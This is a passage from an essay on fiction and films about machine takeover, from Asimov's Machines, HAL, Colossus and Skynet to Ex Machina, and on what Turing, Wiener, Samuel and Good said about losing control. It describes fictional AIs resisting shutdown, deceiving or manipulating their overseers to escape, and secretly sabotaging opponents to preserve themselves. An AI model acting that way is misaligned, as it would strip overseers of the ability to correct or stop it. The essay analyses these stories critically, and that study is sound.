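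Calvin tells him that he has it backwards. Nobody can effectively disobey a Machine, she says, because it allows for disobedience in advance. If a steel director always makes a tenth more than his instructions say, the Machine can ask for about nine percent less than it wants and get the right amount. She concludes that the errors must be deliberate. She thinks that the Machines have replaced "a human being" in the First Law with "humanity". Economic disruption harms humanity, and losing the Machines would disrupt the economy more than anything else, so the Machines must protect themselves, which they do by arranging small failures that make their opponents lose their positions.

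Self-preservation is the last of the Three Laws, and in "Runaround" the First Law overrides it as soon as Powell is in danger. Calvin reasons that, for the Machines, self-preservation has become part of the First Law. A Machine that considers itself essential to humanity can therefore justify acting against anyone who threatens it, though she assures Byerley that it will do as little harm as possible.

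Calvin's evidence is thin. Byerley's theory also explains why members of the Society did badly, since anyone who ignored the Machines would get worse results. Two details fit her theory better. The canal engineer, Villafranca, insisted that he had followed the Machine and that its answer had later changed, and another member, Vrasayana, lost his plant to a more efficient competitor after his Machine failed to warn him. But Villafranca had good reason to blame the Machine, and Calvin admits that she is guessing. Her theory also leaves no way to detect a real malfunction, because she would count every error as part of the plan and every refusal to explain as kindness.

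Byerley calls Calvin's conclusion horrible. "Perhaps how wonderful!" she replies, and says there will be no more wars. *I, Robot* leans toward Calvin's view, although according to Deseret News, Asimov leaves the reader to decide between them. Calvin is the book's heroine and the expert whose judgment has usually been right, and on the opening pages she calls robots a cleaner, better breed than people. Asimov had spent ten years arguing that well-designed robots wouldn't seize power, but in the book's last story they hold power, and he presents this as a good thing.

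In 1909, Forster had already written about people handing control to machines. By 1950, the leading American science fiction magazine had published two stories on the idea in three years. The machines obeyed in both, but one story presented the handover as a nightmare and the other as a rescue.

The Polish writer Lem also wrote short stories about machine takeover, including "The Friend", but his clearest account of how it might happen is a speech in his detective novel *The Investigation*. A character imagines two powers in an arms race. Once their weapons reach their limits, they have to improve the brain that gives the commands. Human brains can't be made perfect, so both sides build electronic strategists. As in chess, a machine that looks ten moves ahead beats one that looks eight or nine. Looking further ahead takes a bigger machine, so each side has to keep enlarging its own.

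The machine needs more and more information to plan with, and begins to decide matters that have little to do with fighting, from steel production to the style of infantry uniforms. "Once you create this kind of brain you have to listen to it", the character says. The brain first wants to be made bigger. If a parliament stops to debate the money it asks for, the other side may pull ahead, so parliament can no longer make the decisions. In the end two machines play against each other, with the world as their chessboard.

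In this account, people can't take back control because each side is afraid of the other. Nobody has given a badly worded order, and neither machine has a goal beyond winning the game it was built for. The bigger machine doesn't have to be the better strategist, as long as both governments think it is. D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) also starts with a defense computer on each side.

### A machine that hates

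In Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", the Cold War has become a world war too complicated for human commanders, so the United States, Russia and China have each built a vast underground computer to manage it. One computer becomes conscious, joins itself to the others and kills everyone on Earth except four men and a woman. When the story opens, the combined machine, AM, has kept them alive and tortured them for 109 years.

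AM has a grievance, as Shelley's creature did. Its makers unintentionally gave it a mind, then left it buried underground with nothing to do but wage war. It can think but can't go anywhere or make anything of its own, and it hates humanity for this. The survivors have no plan for defeating it. They walk for weeks toward ice caves where AM has let them believe there is canned food. They find the cans but have nothing to open them with. In the fighting that follows, Ted, the narrator, realizes that AM can't bring back the dead. He and Ellen, the only woman, kill the other three men, and then he kills her. AM turns him into a soft, mouthless creature that can't hurt itself.

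This is an outright revolt, but Ted ends up in a situation somewhat like Underhill's. Both live under a machine that will not let them physically harm themselves and has left them nothing to do. Williamson's humanoids act out of something like devotion and AM out of hatred, so a reader who worried only about a machine's motives would trust the humanoids despite the similar result.

### The war, the bomb and automation

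Critics often connect stories like these with the atomic bomb, and Williamson made the connection himself for "With Folded Hands". He told McCaffery that he wrote it just after the Second World War, when the shadow of the bomb had fallen over science fiction, and that it grew from a general feeling that inventions made with the best intentions might have disastrous results. He also traced it to an abandoned story about an astronaut whose robot companion was physically superior to him in every way, which led him to the theme that "the perfect machine would prove to be perfectly destructive". A third source was his childhood on isolated ranches, where adults he loved protected him so much that he felt trapped, though he said he recognized this only when he looked back at the story much later. The interview took place in the mid-1980s, nearly forty years after publication, and he may have remembered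 the story's origins as neater than they were.

Campbell's editorial in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction* praises Teflon, a new plastic that could withstand the corrosive uranium compound used in making the bomb. Teflon resists everything so well that its manufacturers can hardly mold it, and Campbell called the editorial "Too Perfect Plastic". A few pages later, Underhill tells a humanoid, "You're too perfect!" The echo is probably a coincidence, but the same issue gave readers both pride in new technology and alarm about it.

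Williamson also believed that people had been proud of technology and optimistic about the future until Hiroshima. That may be true of the public, but *R.U.R.* and "The Metal Giants" were both more than fifteen years old by 1945, so the bomb can't have created the theme in fiction. At most, it gave writers a new reason to return to the theme and a real example of scientists losing control of what they had made.

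The link between the bomb and Asimov's stories is mostly a matter of inference. Deseret News quotes him as saying that the bomb "made science fiction respectable", but that concerns the genre's reputation, not the origin of any story. In "The Evitable Conflict", Byerley recalls that the twentieth century began a new series of ideological wars, this time with atomic weapons, and that robots arrived in time to end them. The bomb is therefore an argument for the Machines, because people who own such weapons need something wiser to look after them, whereas Williamson had drawn the opposite lesson from it.

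"Little Lost Robot" doesn't mention the bomb, although it came out only nineteen months after Hiroshima and takes place among young physicists working with radiation at a remote, secret base under a general. The setting recalls Los Alamos, but this resemblance is the only evidence of a link. "Runaround" came out before the bomb. The scholar Leslie Fernandez, whom Deseret News also quotes, says that Asimov was usually concerned with how humans could live with robots without having to fear them. That description fits "Runaround" well, and it makes the story a response to other people's fiction more than to the war.

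Lem and Ellison put the Cold War explicitly into their plots, but the plots don't show whether either man personally expected computers to take over. Williamson, who was unsympathetic to the younger generation, told McCaffery that the New Wave, the experimental science fiction of the 1960s, came from a "wrong headed terror of technology" and ignorance of science. He named Ellison among the writers whose careers the movement had helped to launch. The complaint is odd coming from Williamson, who wrote "With Folded Hands", and it was about the whole movement rather than Ellison's story in particular.

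Worry about automation may not explain the fear in these stories, even though jobs come up throughout them. Williamson didn't mention automation when he explained where his humanoids came from. In *I, Robot*, labor unions begin to oppose robots once the machines have learned to talk, and the Society for Humanity grows out of a movement that objects to unfair competition from robots, but Asimov's characters treat the unions' objection as a nuisance. Not everyone in "With Folded Hands" minds losing his work, either. One of Underhill's salesmen telephones to resign because he now has a humanoid, which tells him he doesn't have to work any more.

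## Films from 2001: A Space Odyssey to the 2020s

Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, released in April 1968, a year after Ellison's story, features a computer that kills most of a spaceship's crew. Paula Murphy calls the computer, HAL 9000, probably the best-known artificial intelligence in film. She examined more than 50 films for her book *AI in the Movies*, and in The Conversation (2024) she argues that the fear of AI on screen has stayed "remarkably consistent". She says films have repeatedly shown machines that can't be trusted, rebel and try to overpower people. In her account, films tied this fear to the Cold War in the 1950s, the space race in the 1960s and 1970s, video games in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s.

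Murphy lists two films that had malevolent computers before HAL, *The Invisible Boy* (1957) and Jean-Luc Godard's *Alphaville* (1965). But Bob Mondello, a critic for the American broadcaster NPR, says in Michigan Public's *'Open the pod bay door, HAL'* that HAL was a shock in 1968, because film robots until then had been strong rather than clever and had generally done someone else's bidding.

The seven films below are all well known, and in each of them people lose control of a machine. They can therefore show how such stories have changed, but not how common they are.

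### A computer with a secret

HAL runs almost everything on *Discovery One*, a ship on its way to Jupiter. Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake. Three others are in hibernation and depend on HAL for life support. HAL tells an interviewer that no computer of its type has ever made a mistake, and then reports that a part in the ship's antenna is about to fail. Bowman fetches the part and finds nothing wrong with it. Mission Control says that an identical computer on Earth disagrees with HAL, and HAL attributes the disagreement to human error.

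The two men shut themselves in a small pod, where HAL can't hear them, and agree to disconnect it if it turns out to be wrong. HAL reads their lips through the window. When Poole goes outside to put the part back, HAL takes over his pod and sends him tumbling into space with a severed air line. Bowman goes after him in another pod. While Bowman is away, HAL switches off the sleeping men's life support, and then it refuses to let him back in, with the famous line "I'm sorry, Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that." Bowman gets in through the emergency airlock without a helmet, climbs into the computer's core and pulls out its memory units one by one while HAL begs him to stop. He succeeds in shutting HAL down, but four of the five crew are already dead.

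2001: A Space Odyssey doesn't explain why HAL tries to kill the crew. HAL says the mission is too important for the men to endanger, which could be its real reason or an excuse for saving itself. Two scenes offer hints. Just before it reports a fault, HAL asks Bowman whether he has had any doubts about the mission. After Bowman disconnects HAL, a recorded message reveals that the ship is investigating an alien signal, and that HAL was the only one of those running the ship who knew.

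The full explanation comes from Arthur C. Clarke's novel, which he wrote alongside the screenplay and published a couple of months after the film opened. In the novel, HAL is designed to pass on information accurately, but it also has orders to hide the aim of the mission from Bowman and Poole. It can't do both, and it reasons that if the crew were dead it would have nobody to lie to. This reasoning is poor, because killing the crew would give HAL much more to lie about. Clarke's sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), and its 1984 film adaptation repeat the explanation and blame the officials who gave the orders.

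On its own, the film shows a refusal that turns into a revolt aboard one ship. The explanation makes the killings the result of a malfunction that HAL's managers caused, so HAL resembles Speedy, the robot in "Runaround" that runs in circles because two sound rules conflict.

Clarke and Kubrick had considered a much safer machine. In an early draft, the designer of a robot called Socrates demonstrates it by ordering it to turn off the oxygen to two hibernating men. Socrates refuses and cites Asimov's First Law.

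### The perfect defense system

*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), which Joseph Sargent directed from D. F. Jones's 1966 novel, begins with the United States deliberately handing control of its own and its allies' nuclear weapons to a computer built by Dr. Charles Forbin. The computer sits inside the Rocky Mountains with its own reactor and a radioactive moat, so that nobody can tamper with it. The President proudly calls it the perfect defense system. In the novel, he is glad to be rid of the responsibility and dismisses Forbin's doubts.

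Colossus soon announces that the Soviets have a computer system too, called Guardian, and asks for a link to it. Both governments agree. The computers start with simple multiplication and quickly move on to mathematics that nobody can follow, in a language of their own. The alarmed leaders cut the link. Colossus then fires a missile at a Soviet oil field, and Guardian fires one at an air base in Texas. The leaders restore the link in time for Colossus to shoot down Guardian's missile, but the other one destroys the oil field and a nearby town.

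Forbin and his colleagues can't attack Colossus, so they try to trick it. Forbin pretends to have an affair with another scientist, Cleo Markham, hoping that Colossus will stop watching them in bed and they can plot there. The programmers try to overload it with a doctored test program, and Colossus has the men responsible executed. The two governments start secretly replacing the triggers of their missiles with fakes. Colossus lets them carry on for a while, then detonates two of the missiles and kills thousands of people. It offers the world a choice between "the peace of plenty and content, or the peace of unburied dead". It tells Forbin that he will come to love it, and he answers "Never!" The film ends there, but the novel ends with "Never?"

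By this point the handover has become a revolt, since Colossus kills people to stay in power. But it still prevents war, as its makers intended. Asimov's Machines also ended war, but their opponents lost only their careers. Forbin makes the same mistake as Sledge in "With Folded Hands" by protecting his machine from everyone who might interfere with it, including himself. At first, each government has a reason to keep its computer running because the other side has one too. That reason disappears once Colossus and Guardian join forces, but people still can't get their weapons back.

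### A game of thermonuclear war

In a surprise drill in John Badham's *WarGames* (1983), many Air Force officers refuse to turn the keys that would launch their missiles. Engineers at NORAD, the command that watches North America for attack, decide that people are the weak point. They replace the officers in the launch centers with WOPR, a computer that constantly runs simulated wars and learns from them.

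In *WarGames* (1983), David Lightman, a high school student in Seattle, has his computer dial one telephone number after another in search of a games company. He reaches the military computer WOPR instead, guesses the password that its designer, Stephen Falken, left behind, and chooses a game called Global Thermonuclear War. David plays the Soviet side, and officers at NORAD see the attack on their screens and believe it is real. He breaks the connection, but WOPR continues the game and sends NORAD more and more signs of a Soviet attack.

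The computer WOPR in *WarGames* (1983) acts without malice. It is trying to win a game that somebody asked it to play, and it can't tell a simulated war from a real one. When David asks whether this is a game or real, it replies, "What's the difference?" Powell says almost the same about Cutie's beliefs in "Reason", but the robot's false picture of the world happens to do no harm, whereas WOPR would kill real people by winning its game.

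In *WarGames*, the generals have handed the launch decision to a computer, WOPR, and an accident reveals that they can't take it back. WOPR isn't rebelling, and it isn't trying to rule NORAD or protect itself. It keeps going because nobody can log in to order it to stop. The generals consider unplugging it, but the missile silos would treat the loss of WOPR as a sign that an enemy had destroyed NORAD, and would launch everything.

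Falken and David prevent the first disaster by persuading the officers to hold back their counterattack until the Soviet missiles actually land. The bases on the target list report that nothing has hit them. But WOPR is still trying to finish the game and starts working out the launch codes. Falken and David set it to play tic-tac-toe against itself, which always ends in a draw between good players. WOPR then simulates all its nuclear wars in the same way, finds no winner in any of them and decides that "the only winning move is not to play". It gives up control of the missiles and suggests a game of chess.

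### Skynet and the Matrix

In *The Terminator* (1984), people have again given a computer network control of their defenses, but the director, James Cameron, keeps this in the background. Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029, tells a Los Angeles waitress, Sarah Connor, that the network, Skynet, was "trusted to run it all". It became intelligent, decided that all human beings were a threat and started a nuclear war. Its machines then rounded up the survivors for extermination. By 2029, a resistance led by Sarah's future son is about to win, so Skynet sends a killer back in time to murder her before he is born.

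The killer, a machine that looks like a man, shoots its way through a police station to reach Sarah. Reese dies blowing it in half, and Sarah crushes what is left in a hydraulic press. She has saved herself and her son but done nothing to Skynet, and at the end she drives toward a storm with the war still to come. This is the plainest revolt of the seven. Cameron explained more fully how it started in *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), where Skynet's operators realize that it has become conscious and try to switch it off, and it responds by launching its missiles.

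The machines have already won when *The Matrix* (1999), written and directed by the Wachowskis, begins. Morpheus, the captain of a small crew of free people, doesn't know which side started the war, but he knows that humans darkened the sky to deprive the machines of solar power. The machines now grow humans for energy, keeping them in pods while their minds live in a simulation of the year 1999. Agent Smith, one of the programs that police the simulation, talks about the conquest as if it had been a handover: "as soon as we started thinking for you it really became our civilization".

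Most of the captives don't know they have lost anything. Cypher, one of Morpheus's crew, does know, and he betrays his friends in exchange for going back into the simulation with his memory erased. The others fight by entering the simulation and breaking its rules, and their ship carries an electromagnetic weapon that disables nearby machines. The hacker Neo learns to break the rules well enough to destroy Smith. He promises to show other people the truth, but the machines still hold everyone they held at the start.

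### Ava and the Entity

In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), Nathan Bateman, the head of a search-engine company, is careful to give his machine no power. He keeps Ava, a robot with a woman's face, locked in an apartment in his remote house. He invites one of his programmers, Caleb Smith, to spend a week judging whether she can really think. Nathan already plans to wipe her memory and build a better model.

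Nathan is actually testing whether Ava can manipulate Caleb into helping her escape. She has learned to cause power cuts, which stop Nathan's main cameras and let her speak to Caleb privately. She seems to fall in love with him, and he agrees to reprogram the doors so that a power cut will open them. Nathan has been watching on a battery-powered camera and tells Caleb he knows about the plan, but Caleb replies that he has already carried it out.

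In *Ex Machina* (2014), Nathan's locks are good enough to hold Ava, a robot he has built, but he has designed a test that she can pass only by getting someone to open them. She persuades Caleb, the programmer Nathan brought in to assess her, to do it. When she leaves her room, Nathan breaks off her forearm, but she and Kyoko, another of his robots, stab him to death. Ava covers her metal body with artificial skin from older models, leaves Caleb locked in the house and flies off in the helicopter meant for him. Like the creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, she has good reason to resent her maker. Her revolt is limited to one household, and she doesn't try to rule anybody. She goes to stand at a busy city intersection, as she had told Caleb she wanted to do.

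In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), the Entity is an American cyberweapon that has begun to act for itself and has no body to lock up. It first appears on a Russian submarine, where it makes the crew see an enemy vessel that isn't there. The torpedo they fire at this vessel turns round and sinks them. The Entity then spreads through the world's computer networks. American intelligence officials no longer trust any digital record, so they have rooms full of people copying files on typewriters.

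In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), the great powers all want to control the Entity, a rogue artificial intelligence. To do so, they need a two-part key to the compartment in a wrecked submarine that holds its original code. Only the secret agent Ethan Hunt wants to destroy the Entity, and he has the key when the film ends. In the sequel, *The Final Reckoning* (2025), the Entity takes over one country's nuclear weapons after another, and Hunt's team traps it in a storage device just as it is about to fire them. The films combine a machine's revolt with the older worry that the wrong people will control the machine.

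### What stays the same

| Film | What the machine is after | How far its power reaches | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *2001* | Unexplained; in the novel, a way out of conflicting orders | One ship | Bowman removes its memory |
| *Colossus* | Peace under its own rule | The world's missiles | Nothing |
| *WarGames* | Winning the game | American missiles | It learns that nobody can win |
| *The Terminator* | The end of a human threat | The world, and the past | Sarah destroys one killer, not Skynet |
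| *The Matrix* | Energy | Nearly every human mind | Neo destroys one agent, not the system |
| *Ex Machina* | Escape | One house | Nothing |
| *Dead Reckoning* and its sequel | Its own survival and human extinction | Every network | Hunt's team traps it |

In most of these films, the violence follows an attempt to switch the machine off or weaken it, a more specific pattern than the rebellion Murphy describes. Viewers repeatedly see that an off switch may be useless or dangerous by the time anyone needs it. HAL starts killing after it learns that the astronauts may disconnect it. Colossus fires its first missile when the leaders cut its link to Guardian. Ava kills a man who was going to wipe her memory, and the 1991 version of Skynet strikes back at operators who are trying to shut it down. The machines of *The Matrix* turn to human bodies for power after people block out the sun. Even WOPR,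 which has no interest in its own survival, is wired so that unplugging it would start the war.

The machines' motives vary more. Murphy writes in The Conversation that people mostly fear AIs will become too powerful and try to become their masters. Colossus and the machines of *The Matrix* fit that description, but WOPR has no plans to rule anyone, and Ava mainly wants to get away from the two men in the house.

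The periods don't match her scheme very closely either. HAL belongs to the space race, and *The Matrix*, with its hackers and simulated world, suits the early internet. But *Colossus*, released in 1970, is a Cold War film. *WarGames* features video games, but its danger comes from nuclear missiles, as does Skynet's a year later. Nuclear missiles still appear in *The Final Reckoning*, more than thirty years after the Cold War ended. Filmmakers seem to add the latest technology without dropping the old threat, perhaps because nuclear weapons remain the quickest way for a computer to kill everyone.

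A clearer change is that the machines begin to pass for people. HAL, Colossus and WOPR never pretend to be human. The Terminator looks like a man and finds Sarah by imitating her mother's voice on the telephone. Smith looks like a man in a suit, Ava covers her mechanical body with artificial skin, and the Entity imitates one of Hunt's friends over the radio. Murphy traces human-looking film robots back to *Westworld* (1973), in which amusement-park robots malfunction. She counts the fear that machines may be hiding among us as one of the main fears in these films.

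The machines also become harder to reach physically. A man can climb into HAL's core, but Colossus is inside a mountain, and the Entity doesn't depend on any single computer. The trend isn't steady, since *Ex Machina* confines its AI to a locked house. Even the *Mission: Impossible* films give Hunt a physical target, the Entity's original code, which is at the bottom of the sea.

Mondello sees more change than Murphy does. In Michigan Public, he writes that people worried about ceding control to technology in the late twentieth century and worry about losing control of it in the twenty-first. The seven films fit this fairly well. Governments willingly give their weapons to Colossus, WOPR and Skynet, while nobody means to give Ava or the Entity any power over people. But the evidence from this century is only two stories, and there are exceptions, such as Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008), in which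 people on a giant spaceship have let machines do everything for so long that they can barely walk.

### The need for a villain

James Cameron got the idea for *The Terminator* from a dream he had while ill in Rome, in which a metal torso armed with kitchen knives dragged itself out of an explosion. He developed it into a slasher film inspired by John Carpenter's *Halloween*. *WarGames* began as a script about a dying scientist and a gifted boy, with no computers in the plot. Neither project started from a fear that computers would take over, so it is risky to treat the finished films as records of public dread. A machine is a convenient threat for a thriller because the writer doesn't have to give it a childhood or politics, and the hero can destroy it without committing murder.

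Even *I, Robot* (2004), which borrows Asimov's title and his Three Laws, has Will Smith fight the kind of robot rebellion that Asimov was sick of. The film's central computer concludes that protecting humanity means taking away people's freedom. In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", Calvin theorizes that the Machines have reached much the same conclusion. That story ends with two people discussing the idea in an office, an ending that a big-budget action film could not have used.

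Some odd choices in *The Matrix* also serve the plot. Humans survive the conquest because the story requires people to free, but the film's explanation is that the machines collect their body heat. A person at rest gives off about 100 watts, roughly the energy in a day's food spread over 24 hours, so the machines would get at least as much energy by burning the food. Morpheus says they also have a form of fusion, in which case they hardly need the people.

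Computer companies don't seem to have worried much that such films would frighten their customers. Control Data Corporation lent the makers of *Colossus* its computers free of charge, with the company's name visible on them. IBM, which advised on *2001*, accepted HAL's murders as long as the film didn't link the equipment failure to IBM. *Colossus* drew a small audience. It took about $309,000 in the theaters that *Variety* tracked, on a budget of $2 million. *WarGames*, which President Reagan watched, took almost $125 million worldwide. Ticket sales also depend on stars and publicity, so they don't prove that people preferred the machine in *WarGames*, which learns its lesson, to the one in *Colossus*, which doesn't. The existence of *Colossus* also doesn't prove that people longed for or dreaded such a machine.

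Still, the need for a villain doesn't explain why writers keep choosing computers rather than sharks or foreign spies, or why the computers so often hold weapons that people gave them on purpose. *WarGames* doesn't even have a villain in the usual sense, since WOPR means no harm. Writers have to choose a threat that viewers will accept for the length of a film, so these films suggest that many people could imagine a computer starting a war. But people can imagine such a war, and enjoy a film about it, without worrying that it will happen.

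Mondello assumes that the fears come first and that Hollywood exploits them. He also notes that Hollywood leaves out problems that aren't very cinematic, such as how AI was already making university writing courses hard to teach in 2023. If he is right, films show only the fears that make good scenes, and exaggerate them.

### Friendly machines

Murphy acknowledges that films have questioned the fear more in recent decades, and mentions the trash-collecting robot in *WALL-E* as an example of a more positive portrayal. But likable film robots, like the term "artificial intelligence", date from 1956, when Robby the Robot appeared in *Forbidden Planet* and researchers met at Dartmouth College to discuss thinking machines. In *The Invisible Boy* the following year, Robby defeats the evil supercomputer. The droids R2-D2 and C-3PO have been popular since *Star Wars* in 1977. Without a count of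 friendly machines in films, it is hard to say whether they have become more common or are just easier to remember.

Friendly machines often appear in the same film as a dangerous one. In *WALL-E*, the robot hero boards a spaceship whose autopilot has a red eye like HAL's. The autopilot refuses the captain's order to return to Earth because it has secret instructions to stay away, and the captain has to struggle to his feet to switch it off. In *Terminator 2*, the resistance reprograms a Terminator of the same model as the killer in the first film and sends it back in time to protect Sarah's son. It obeys the boy and fights a more advanced machine that Skynet has sent to kill him.

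Kubrick spent decades developing a film about a robot child who loves his adoptive mother. He passed it on to Steven Spielberg, who released it as *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* in 2001. The boy, David, outlives the human race but hasn't harmed it, and Mondello didn't find this at all threatening. In Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with Samantha, his computer's operating system. She grows beyond his understanding and eventually leaves, along with the other systems like her. Her users have lost control of her completely, since they can't make her stay, but the only harm she does them is heartbreak.

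R2-D2 is disobedient too. Early in *Star Wars*, its new owner, Luke Skywalker, wants to see the rest of a recorded message. R2-D2 suggests that it could play the message if Luke took off its restraining bolt, the device that keeps it from running away. Luke takes off the bolt, and R2-D2 runs away. Ava uses a similar trick to get out of Nathan's house in *Ex Machina*, but R2-D2 is on a mission for the rebels, and hardly anyone watching wants Luke to stop it.

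## What scientists and officials said about the stories

Some of the people who built or studied thinking machines also read and quoted the stories, and some helped to make *2001*. Their papers, lectures and recollections can show whether fiction influenced the experts or the other way round. A scientist who names a book was at least thinking about it, but one who only describes something that also happens in a film may have thought of it independently.

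### Turing and *Erewhon*

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion program, the British mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon overtake people, since they would never die and could improve their thinking by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", he concluded, citing Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). In the novel, a traveler finds a country whose people destroyed their machines long ago, after a professor persuaded them that machines were evolving and would replace mankind.

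Turing's mother recalled that he was particularly fond of Butler's *Erewhon*, and she thought it might have started him thinking about building an intelligent machine. That is only her guess, but his debt to Butler for the image of a takeover by machines is on record.

Turing was gloomier and funnier in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, which the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951. He said that even if people could keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly ...". He compared this to the humiliation of being overtaken by the pig or the rat. Wilks (2019) discusses the passage alongside HAL in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, but HAL threatened its crew's lives, whereas Turing's concern in this talk was human pride.

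Scholars disagree about how seriously to take Turing's predictions. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, dismissed them as "comic-strip stuff". Others read them as satire with a serious point, aimed at intellectuals who thought nothing could rival them. Turing did say that intellectuals would oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs. I think he was teasing his listeners about a possibility he believed in, since he made similar arguments in several other papers and talks between 1947 and 1951.

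### Wiener's genie and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. He wrote that this belief had led people to laugh at Butler's prediction that machines would take control.

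Wiener's main counterexample was a program that played checkers. A simple program gives fixed weights to such things as the number of pieces it has captured, and chooses the move with the highest total. A learning program also adjusts those weights to fit the past games that were won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, the program could beat the person who had written it. He concluded that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers.

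He also worried about speed. He argued that people may be able to understand anything a machine does, but only after it has finished, just as a driver may see a wall too late to stop. A computer running a bottle factory for maximum output could bankrupt the owner with unsold stock before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so its makers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and still destroy the country. This is close to the plot of *WarGames*, but I know of no evidence that the film's writers took it from Wiener.

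Wiener used old stories to explain the danger: the sorcerer's apprentice, the fisherman's genie in the *Arabian Nights* and W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. The magic in these tales grants exactly what people ask for, which may be very different from what they want. Wiener had already used the monkey's paw in a 1949 essay for *The New York Times*, which the paper never printed, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*.

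Fiction clearly affected how Wiener explained the danger, but there is less reason to think it made him afraid. His argument depends on machines learning, acting quickly and having badly chosen goals, and it would still hold without the story of the monkey's paw. The stories he chose don't have robots in them. In a 1964 interview, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, U.S. News & World Report asked him whether computers might get the upper hand. He said they definitely might if people weren't realistic, and blamed "intellectual laziness", which is closer to a worry that people will hand over control than that machines will revolt.

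Arthur Samuel of IBM had written the company's checkers program, so Wiener was using Samuel's own work to argue against Samuel's view. Samuel replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out only what people have put in. Its apparent intentions are either the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel accepted that a program might one day change its own rules, or that one machine might design a better one, but only because people had told it how. He saw an unbridgeable gap between carrying out human wishes, however elaborately, and having a will of one's own.

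Samuel's reply is a good answer to Butler and to Wiener's comparison of clever machines to clever slaves who come to dominate their masters. It isn't a good answer to the bottle factory, which ruins its owner without having a will. It even supports Wiener here, because a machine that acts only on intentions "specified in advance" will also act on badly specified ones. Samuel objected to the genie because it is magical, but Wiener had mentioned it as an example of something that carries out requests literally.

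Samuel did not change his mind, and in *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962) he called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Almost twenty years later, he drafted comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani on an earlier, calmer paper by Wiener. Samuel (1981) accused the later Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and called his fears largely unjustified. He also noted that Wiener had been calm in 1952 partly because Wiener had expected computers always to be far cruder than brains, and that microchips had since greatly narrowed the gap. In one draft, Samuel guessed that Wiener would have been even more frightened if he had foreseen the chips.

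### Good's last invention, and the advisers to *2001*

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, predicted an "explosion" of machines designing better machines in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He thought it could end in "a Utopia" or in "the extermination of the human race", and wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people.

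He set out the argument more carefully in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could do the same, and human intelligence would be "left far behind". People would therefore never need to invent anything after the first such machine, as long as it was "docile enough" to explain how to control it.

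The step from designing a better machine to an intelligence explosion is the weakest. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, which would slow the process. The condition that the machine be docile is also strange, because it makes people depend on the machine to tell them how to control it.

Good remarked that people seldom made this point outside science fiction, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." He mentioned a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job, and answered that such a machine could still improve itself bit by bit. Because he treated the story as an objection worth answering, his reply is unusually direct evidence that fiction entered a scientist's reasoning. He didn't give the story's title or author. Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" describes ten rounds of brains designing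 better brains, but the resemblance doesn't show that Good had it in mind.

Good's 1965 paper argues for building an ultraintelligent machine as well as warning about it. It opens by saying that the survival of man depends on building one early. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that Good changed his mind. In autobiographical notes from 1998, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Rough Type's *The last invention* suggests that people lost faith in computers as computers became familiar. Good gave a different reason, which is much like the arms race in Lem's *The Investigation*.

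Stanley Kubrick consulted Good about supercomputers for *2001*, and also consulted Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. Minsky told the researcher David Stork, for the book *HAL's Legacy* (1997), that Kubrick had asked him what computers would look like and whether they could plausibly speak well by 2001. Minsky also recalled persuading Kubrick to replace a colorful set for HAL's interior with plain boxes. IBM's consultants suggested that a computer for such a mission would be big enough for a man to go inside, as Bowman does when he disconnects HAL. Frederick Ordway, from NASA, was the main adviser on the spacecraft and other technical matters.

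Here the influence clearly ran from experts to fiction. Clarke's novel even has Minsky and Good discovering in the 1980s how to grow an artificial brain automatically. But the advice on record covers HAL's abilities and appearance, and it doesn't show that any of these men suggested the murders or expected a real computer to kill people.

Minsky had been influenced by fiction himself. In 1992, he told *The New York Times* that after reading Asimov's story "Runaround" as a boy in 1942, he "never stopped thinking about how minds might work". The story made him curious rather than fearful, and he later helped Kubrick create HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

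Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, built on Good's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) but thought Good had missed its most disturbing consequence. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He suggested that science fiction writers may have been the first to feel the effect of this idea, because they had to imagine a future with such machines.

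### What Reagan asked after *WarGames*

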